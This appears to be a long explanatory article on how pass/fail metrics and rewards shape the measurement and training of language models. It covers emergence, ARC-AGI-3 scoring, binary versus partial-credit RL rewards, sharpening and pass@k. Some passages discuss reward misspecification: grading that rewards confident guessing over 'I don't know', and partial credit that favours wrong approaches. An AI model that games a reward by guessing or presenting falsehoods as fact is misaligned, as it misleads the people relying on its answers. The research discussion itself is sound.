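Wei also accepts in theory the objection that a graph with more model sizes would show a continuous rise, but replies that developers train models at widely spaced sizes, such as 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters for Google's PaLM. Even with more sizes on the graph, the flat part of the curve would not show when the rise would begin. The dispute is then more about whether anyone can predict the curve than about whether it is smooth.

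### Predicting the pass rate

Wei's strongest argument was that nobody had shown that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. In the 2022 work, small models' loss on correct answers improved while their task scores stayed at chance, but the researchers could not use that improvement to predict when the scores would rise.

Under the $p^L$ model, a researcher can predict a large model's pass rate by measuring $p$ in small models, extrapolating it and raising it to the power $L$. The last step magnifies any error in the extrapolated $p$. If the researcher predicts $p = 0.95$ and the true value is 0.97, the forecast pass rate for 30-part answers is 21%, but the actual rate is 40%.

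Developers have since made such forecasts work in some cases. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate. Under the $p^L$ model this undoes the distortion, because $\log p^L = L \log p$, which changes smoothly with $p$. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they had to leave out problems that a small model never solved in a large number of attempts, which are the problems where a sudden rise would be most surprising.

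Meta used a two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024, much like one Wei had suggested. Its researchers predicted the large model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions, then converted that loss into a score with a fitted curve. The forecast was only slightly too low. But they needed results from older models that already did well on the questions to fit the curve, and a developer would have no such results for an ability that no model has yet shown.

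*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty with multiple-choice scores, which depend on how the correct option compares with a few specific wrong ones. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too, which are less regular. Even an accurate, smooth measure of the correct answer alone can forecast the score poorly.

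### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. Wei gives the example of transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size. On other tasks, several partial-credit metrics rise steeply at the same model size as the strict metric.

Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply. This is hard to explain by scoring alone. Exact match always rises when $p$ rises, so if it falls over several model sizes by more than noise could explain, the models' answers must have been getting worse.

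Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss in training instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on test tasks, whatever their size. On several tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then improved. The threshold was still there when the researchers scored multiple-choice tasks with continuous measures. Their result suggests that some abilities do begin at a certain point, but that the point is a level of general skill at predicting text, not a number of parameters. (The value 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.)

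Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. On artificial tasks that required handling longer inputs than those in training, most copies either succeeded or failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful copies changed gradually with size. A researcher who trains one copy at each size may therefore see a sudden jump, while another using different seeds may see it at a different size or not at all. Each model has or lacks the ability, and the probability that training produces it changes smoothly.

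Researchers have also found sudden changes within single training runs. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads form within a short period early in training, when the model also abruptly becomes better at using earlier text to predict later text and the loss curve has a bump. All of these measures are continuous. Induction heads are still a standard example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, uses them as the case study in its discussion of phase transitions.

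Even a sudden change in a continuous measure can have a gradual cause. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network memorized its training examples early on, and its loss on new examples dropped suddenly much later. The researchers found that the network's mechanism for general addition had been growing steadily well before the drop. Examining the network's internals therefore revealed the coming improvement before its pass rate or its loss on new examples did.

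Hong and Hong (2025) provide weaker evidence. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, they trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report a distinct point at which its output changed from fragments to coherent words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual there. One of their measures, the number of correct words, is another exact-match score because every letter must be right, so it would rise fairly suddenly even if the model improved smoothly. Their other measures, such as average word length, avoid this problem, but the experiment covers only one small model.

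Schaeffer and colleagues showed that strict scoring and small test sets can create a jump, and that these two factors explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and in the LaMDA tasks they re-scored. Nobody has shown that the same factors explain every case on the original list. Wei was right that some jumps remain under other metrics, and later work has added better examples. Wei's claim about prediction holds up less well, because developers can now forecast some pass rates, though mainly for abilities that smaller or older models already show to some degree.

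Alpay and Alakkad suggest a way to tell the two kinds of threshold apart. They let a model revise its answer using feedback from an automatic checker that does not reveal the correct answer. In their analysis, revision removes a threshold that comes only from the scoring, because the model can fix its few remaining errors. It does not remove one that exists because the model can't do the arithmetic.

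### Scoring a model and shaping a model

When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric for GPT-3's arithmetic, the model's answers and weights stayed the same. GPT-3 had learned to predict text by lowering a continuous loss, and exact match on sums played no part in that training. Exact match could therefore make the model's progress look sudden without having affected how it learned.

A metric affects what a model learns only when an optimizer uses it. Wei touches on this when defending exact match, calling benchmarks "essentially an 'optimization function' for researchers". Suppose a laboratory tries two training methods on small models and keeps the one with the better exact-match score on 100 ten-part questions. One method produces $p = 0.5$ and the other $p = 0.6$. There is a 49% chance that both models score zero, which would give the laboratory no reason to prefer the better method.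 Token edit distance would almost certainly have identified it. The laboratory's next large model may then be worse because of exact match, even though exact match was not used to train it.

If the laboratory uses exact match as a training reward, the metric directly affects what the model learns, and learning can stall when every attempt fails.

Neither a jump nor a smooth curve on a published graph is evidence about whether a pass/fail criterion harmed training. A model trained with a binary reward might improve smoothly on a graded test, while a model trained on a continuous loss might show a jump when scored by exact match. To find out how a criterion affected learning, researchers have to train models under different criteria and compare them with the same measure.

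### What a tiebreak adds: ARC-AGI-3

A tiebreak adds detail about the answers that pass. The game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how much it adds, because its designers measured efficiency as well as success and have published what they learned.

Each game consists of a series of puzzle levels. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. For a completed level, the score compares the player's number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

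$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A level that the player does not complete scores 0. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 10 scores 100%, one who takes 20 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 scores 1%. (The formula printed in the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%. Its text and the current documentation from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, both give the maximum as 115%.)

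A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, a player who completes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast they play. The final score is the average over all games.

Like KernelBench's score, this average is not strictly lexicographic, because efficiency can outweigh completion. Suppose one player finishes all five levels but takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. That player scores 25% on each level and 25% overall. A second player finishes only the first three levels but matches the baseline on them, and scores 6/15, or 40%. A strictly lexicographic score would rank the first player higher for finishing the game.

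The $p^L$ effect appears again here because a player has to finish each level to reach the next. Suppose a player has the same chance of completing every level it reaches and always matches the baseline. Its average score for a five-level game is 2% if that chance is 20%, 12% if it is 50%, and 46% if it is 80%. If the player steadily got better at working out levels, its score would rise slowly at first and then quickly.

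ARC Prize changed the rule in April 2026, after nearly a million scored attempts on its public games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. The baseline had been the second-best human player on each level, but on at least one level an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the best possible action count. ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median among players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because under the old limit a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

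The higher limit lets a score above 100% on one level make up for a score below 100% on another. In a five-level game, a player who earns 115% on the other levels can take about 30% more actions than the baseline on level 4 and still score 100%. ARC Prize states that an AI with a score of 100% has matched or beaten the human baseline on every level, but under the new rule an AI can score 100% without doing so.

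Another rule also creates a pass mark. To limit costs, testers stop an AI that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. An AI stopped on level 2 of a five-level game never gets to try the last three levels, which carry 12/15 of the weight. The technical report calls the rule's effect on scores negligible because an AI that finished at exactly the cutoff would score only 4% for the level, but this is true only of the level where the AI was stopped.

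### What the efficiency scores revealed

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models it tested scored 0.5%. Half a year later, ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described near-perfect results. In one test setup, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

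ARC Prize had expected AI systems that could finish the games to remain less efficient than people, because they would need far more exploration. Instead, the most advanced systems showed a nearly binary pattern. Once such a system understands how a level works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

If that pattern holds, the tiebreak adds little to a ranking of leading models, because their scores depend almost entirely on which levels they complete. ARC Prize concludes instead that the result confirms the value of measuring efficiency, since a count of completed levels could not have shown how quickly Astra learned them. Both points are reasonable, because counting actions led to the important finding that the counts now matter less for comparing the best AI systems.

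False passes still matter for weaker methods. A program that presses buttons at random solves the first level of one game about once in 355 tries. A pass/fail score would give such a lucky win full credit, but the efficiency score would give it very little if it took many more actions than a person needs. Using efficiency as a tiebreak therefore offers some protection against false passes, but only slow ones.

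The five-times limit may exaggerate the binary pattern somewhat, because a level that a system would have solved with six times the baseline number of actions counts as a failure rather than an inefficient success. But the limit cannot explain why so few of Astra's completed levels took between one and five times the baseline number of actions.

The test setup affects the scores more than the tiebreak does. ARC Prize tests models with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table includes newer results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

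| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Unlike re-scoring fixed answers, changing the harness changes what the model does during the test. Neither alters the weights, but a different harness can turn a failure into a complete success. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The model mainly needed to remember what it had already worked out, although a zero on the later levels had looked like a missing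 ability.

Systems built for the benchmark can also do well with modest equipment. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that an open model scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard after running offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. The contest uses different games from the tests in the table, so the scores are not directly comparable.

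As models approach the top of the scale, the tiebreak stops separating them. A player who uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline reaches the 115% limit on a level, and one who uses half as many as the baseline scores no higher. The limit acts as a second pass mark, for efficiency. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting of reasoning effort, including none, whereas its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Only the raw action counts can show whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100%, plays slightly more efficiently than a typical person or several times more efficiently.

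## What training on a pass/fail reward teaches

A model can learn from a binary reward on a problem only if some of its attempts pass and others fail. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts pass, the variance of the rewards is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all or none do. The training update shrinks along with it. If the update rule only subtracts the mean reward, each pass gets an advantage of $1-p$ and each fail gets $-p$, so the average size of an advantage is $2p(1-p)$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average size $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This falls more slowly as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, but it still reaches zero there.

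A model given only a few attempts at a hard problem will usually fail all of them. The table shows how often a group of 16 attempts produces any update.

| Chance that one attempt passes | All 16 fail | All 16 pass | Group gives an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 99% | 0% | 85% | 15% |

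Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. A typical run also returns to each problem only a few times. In Li and colleagues' run, each of the 3,521 training problems came up about 14 times. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has an 80% chance of never solving it during such a run, unless what it learns from other problems helps.

Uniform groups are common. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems, with ten attempts per problem and up to four tries at each program. Under a binary reward, 60% to 70% of the groups gave no update.

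Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a deliberately trivial task to show how much a model's initial success rate matters. The model had to produce one particular movie quote, and the reward was pass/fail apart from a penalty for length. A model that produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. A smaller one started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. The largest model never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, either before or after training. But after it was first trained on examples of the quote, its success rate rose to 43%, and training with the same reward then raised it to 100%.

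The simplest response is to discard uniform groups. DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, keeps sampling problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This makes each update more informative, but the model still has to produce the discarded attempts. If 65% of groups are uniform, the model must produce nearly three groups, on average, for each useful one. Engineers can also filter out problems that are too easy or too hard, or have the model make more attempts at each problem. A problem with a 1% chance of success needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one pass, and a problem with a 0.1% chance needs 693.

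Discarding and filtering do not help with problems a model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model most needs a new method for these problems.

### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

Partial credit can provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. It is especially easy to give in programming, where a problem usually comes with many tests. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0 under a binary reward but 0.9 under a pass-rate reward, which lets training favor it over programs that pass fewer tests.

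Li and colleagues tested whether this produces better models. They used three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and two collections of programming problems, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. They trained one copy of each model with a binary reward and another with a pass-rate reward, each for 768 steps and with all other settings the same. For the DeepSeek model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, the variant that skips the division by the standard deviation. Each trained model then made 16 attempts at each of 403 new problems.

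The table shows pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and method | Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Binary | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| | Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | Binary | 41.0% | 58.8% |
| | Pass rate | 40.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Binary | 46.4% | 59.1% |
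| | Pass rate | 44.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Binary | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| | Pass rate | 22.8% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 was about the same with the pass-rate reward as with the binary reward, except on Qwen3-4B, where it was lower. Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons. This is suggestive, but each gap is only a few problems. In the first comparison, the binary-trained model solved 15 test problems that the other model missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. The results are stronger evidence that partial credit didn't help than that it hurt.

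The two rewards also produced models with nearly the same abilities. In the first comparison, both models solved the same 2,650 training problems and failed the same 774, so their results matched on 97% of the training problems. The pass-rate reward sped up learning early in the GRPO runs, but its lead disappeared as training continued.

Two refinements did no better. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as the binary reward alone.

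### Why partial credit can mislead

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed only some of a problem's tests, which is evidence against the explanation that the two rewards were almost identical in practice. Among the groups whose pass rates varied at all, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the attempts in those groups scored between 0 and 1. Since the pass-rate reward gave plenty of feedback, they looked at what the model was learning from it.

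They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and found 392 problems on which all 16 of its attempts had failed but for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct program. For each problem, they made one small training update based on the failed attempts, which hardly changed the probability of the correct program. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group of failed attempts, the probability rose noticeably under either reward. For 20 of the problems, they also tried updates based on one failed attempt at a time. Within the same group, some attempts made the correct program more likely and others less likely, so their effects largely canceled out.

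To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It separated programs that needed only a small fix from those that took a wrong approach, such as an unsuitable algorithm, a trick that works only on some inputs, or a method that is too slow. For 318 of the 392 problems, the model had written programs of both kinds. In 116 of those, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable program. In 225 of the 392, training encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach while discouraging at least one fixable program.

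One problem asked for the product of all the other cells for each cell in a grid, given as the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into an enormous number, then divided it by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. A fast solution multiplies the product of the cells before each cell by the product of the cells after it, taking remainders along the way to keep the numbers small. Another attempt was a more useful step toward a correct program, but it contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the pass-rate reward favored the first attempt.

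The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. The judge compared each attempt with a single correct program, so it could label a different but valid algorithm with a small bug as a wrong approach. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with different instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of problems on which a wrong approach outscored every fixable program stayed between 29% and 37%. The share with conflicting updates was 57% in the main analysis but fell as low as 22% in the repeats, so conflicting updates may be less common than the main analysis found.

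Partial credit can slow learning even when it ranks answers correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that gives each answer an internal score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises an answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

Suppose a half-right answer has a probability of 10% and earns 0.5, while the correct answer has a probability of 0.1% and earns 1. The remaining probability is spread over many wrong answers that earn 0. The average reward is 0.051, so the scores initially rise at these rates:

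$$\text{half-right: } 0.10 \times 0.449 = 0.0449$$

$$\text{correct: } 0.001 \times 0.949 = 0.00095$$

The half-right answer's score rises about 47 times as fast as the correct answer's. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the correct answer becomes less likely at first, even though its score is rising. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer starts out rare enough. Giving the half-right answer no credit avoids the delay.

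They found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while a binary reward taught it both. If the two were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. Exceptions included unequal pairs that the model learned quickly with half credit but not with a binary reward.

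### Where partial credit helps

Partial credit succeeds most clearly on problems where a pass/fail reward gives no signal. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria, in which a program sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program had to recognize tapes that contained a given pattern. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle.

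As expected, training with a binary reward made no progress. A pass-rate reward helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Starting with the pass-rate reward and then switching to the binary one worked. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model could solve every test puzzle in the family.

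Strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, and a binary reward can also make the learning itself sudden. Early successes are rare, so updates are small. Each success makes the next one more likely, which makes later updates larger. Suppose the log-odds of passing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. Going from a 0.1% pass rate to 1% then takes about eight times as long as going from 1% to 50%. If that rate is divided by the standard deviation of the reward, as in GRPO, the first stage takes about twice as long as the second. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the model finding the key strategy for the puzzles, which training then reinforced, and both explanations could be right.

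The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a program that passed every test. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the pass-rate stage, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the target. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model well, but similarly difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a number did not.

Clay and colleagues got similar results on the movie quote by rewarding outputs for a small edit distance to the target. With this reward, the model that had reached only 10% with the pass/fail reward got to nearly 50%. But for a version of that model that already produced the quote fairly often, the pass/fail reward worked better, probably because an almost perfect quote earns nearly as much credit as a perfect one when the reward is based on edit distance.

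The researchers also trained a model on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model initially solved the problem in 4% of attempts. Training with a binary reward raised this to 10%, while rewarding five intermediate steps, judged by another language model, raised it to 92%. Good partial credit can therefore make a large difference, but the researchers had to identify the useful steps for one problem whose solution they already knew. Doing so for thousands of problems would be much harder.

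Wang and colleagues tried to improve partial credit automatically. They noticed that on 53% of the programming problems in their training collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs usually passed them. The pass rate therefore mostly measures success on easy tests. If a problem has 95 easy tests and 5 hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 95%, while one that fails 20 easy tests but passes 3 hard ones scores 78%.

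The method gives a test less weight if many attempts pass it, and reduces the weight further if many other tests are about equally hard. It also includes a separate reward for passing every test. The table shows pass@1 on problems from the programming site Codeforces, with up to four tries per program.

| Training reward | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate only | 29.4% |
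| Reweighted tests only | 37.6% |
| Full-pass reward only, in the new method | 34.7% |
| Full-pass reward and raw pass rate | 35.8% |
| Full-pass reward and reweighted tests | 40.4% |

The new method beat standard GRPO by nearly nine points, but about three came from changes unrelated to partial credit. Adding the raw pass rate contributed only one more point, while adding the reweighted tests contributed almost six. The largest improvement was on Codeforces. When models had only one try per program, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, the new method beat a binary reward by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

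A third attempt shows that partial credit can easily reward the wrong thing. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, whether or not it passed a test. In the pilot evaluation, the best version passed at least one test on one of 20 problems. There was no binary-reward version for comparison, so the result is little evidence of whether partial credit helped.

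These results conflict less than they seem. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment could already solve many problems, so a binary reward gave them plenty of mixed groups to learn from. The model in Sun and colleagues' experiment had no successes at first. Its puzzles also shared a strategy, so progress on one could help with the others, while Li and colleagues used thousands of varied problems. These differences may be why starting with a pass-rate reward made such a difference on the puzzles and almost none on ordinary programming problems. Partial credit is most useful for getting a model to its first successes. After that, a binary reward is often better at making its solutions exact.

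### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned new methods, or it may have become more likely to use methods it already had. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. To tell the two apart, they often compare the trained model with the base model, meaning the model before this training, and give both many attempts. If one attempt at a problem passes with probability $p$, then

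$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

This measures reliability at $k=1$ and, at large $k$, whether the model can reach a solution at all. One can rise while the other falls, as in this made-up example with two problems.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

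Problem A gives frequent updates and B gives few, but the model uses the same weights for both, so learning to solve A more reliably can make the unusual approach that B needs even rarer. This can also happen within one problem, where training makes the sampled correct solutions more likely and can make other correct solutions less likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues presented evidence for sharpening. They compared base models with models trained on right-or-wrong rewards using six reinforcement learning algorithms. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that led the trained models to correct answers. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. By contrast,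 training a model on a stronger model's solutions added new ways of reasoning.

More recent work has found similar losses. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a measure of how much post-training reduces the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts, and finds a reduction even when training covers a single subject. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, those pass@64 scores would mean solving 20 problems and then 19, so the fall may represent a single problem.

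Large-$k$ scores are also a flawed measure of ability because they give full credit for one lucky answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right within 256 attempts. A base model's high score may therefore include answers it reached through bad reasoning. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't necessarily fix the reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its reasoning short, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that another model can derive the answer from it.

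The strongest evidence against a general limit is the Manufactoria experiment. The base model failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles, so its average success rate was very probably below about 0.02%. After training, it could solve them all. Most people would call this learning a new ability, because a method that a model almost never produces is of no practical use until training makes it reliable. It can also be called sharpening, because a language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability.

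Clay and colleagues argue that the supposed limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their AIME and movie-quote results support this only in part, because the success rates before training were already 4% and 0.5%. The Manufactoria result is better evidence because the model had no observed successes before training.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend what models could solve by adding a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of those problems before continuing with a binary reward. They tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Compared with the base models, ordinary training with a binary reward lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8.

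Ordinary training with a binary reward affects models very differently, which the average doesn't show. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12% to 37% on the AIME 2025 problems, but lowered a Llama model's from 74% to 55% on another test.

Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the teaching and further training, the models solved 226 of them. But the number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so the models must also have failed 38 that they could solve before. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) makes the related point that a higher pass@k does not prove that a model has kept everything it could do before.

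Cai and colleagues' main comparison omits models that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the solutions and the reinforcement learning each contributed. The result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's solutions can add abilities that a binary reward alone does not.

What a pass/fail reward teaches a model may depend mostly on what the model can do before this training begins. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that there may be no single answer for every starting point. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses models whose earlier training the researchers controlled to see how that training affects which strategies reinforcement learning later selects and strengthens. Most of the experiments described here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they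 don't show how much more a larger model could improve with longer training.

Some researchers now use pass@k as the training objective in order to preserve a wider range of solutions. This changes which problems matter most. The slope of $1-(1-p)^k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and multiplying it by the original $p(1-p)$ gives an update proportional to

$$k\,p\,(1-p)^k.$$

This weight is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$. Ordinary training, with $k=1$, therefore puts the most weight on problems the model solves half the time, while $k=16$ puts the most weight on those it solves about 6% of the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) develops a method that uses $k$ to control the amount of sharpening without making $k$ attempts at each problem. A larger $k$ puts more weight on rare successes, but the model still has to succeed sometimes.

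## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A binary reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a correct answer the model was sure of, and it gives "I don't know" no more credit than a confident mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact. In one example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

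Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then scores $p$ on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If two models face 100 four-option questions that neither can answer, the one that always guesses scores about 25, and the one that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

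If engineers use the same rule as a training reward, its effect depends on how often guesses succeed. Suppose a model guesses in eight of its 16 attempts at a question and says "I don't know" in the other eight. If at least one guess is right, training makes that guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If none is right, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. The chance that at least one guess is right is about 90% with four options, but about 2% with 365 possible birthdays. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also finds the argument that this grading rewards guessing stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a model with no relevant knowledge gains by guessing.

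### A penalty for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)k,$$

which is above 0 only when $p > k/(1+k)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k)$ equal to $t$ and solve for $k$:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

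| Confidence threshold | Penalty | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75, and a wrong answer earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

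Penalties like these are common in exams for people. India's engineering entrance exam uses them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers use them. The first is to state the threshold and the penalty in the question. A secret penalty favors whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the designer wanted. If the question states the threshold, a model can adjust to it, and the same model can be the best at every threshold. Testers can also check whether the model answers more selectively as the threshold rises.

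The second proposal is to add penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that answers "I don't know" may do well on one hallucination test but will lose points on all the other benchmarks.

### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that were prominent on public leaderboards in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics test MATH, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

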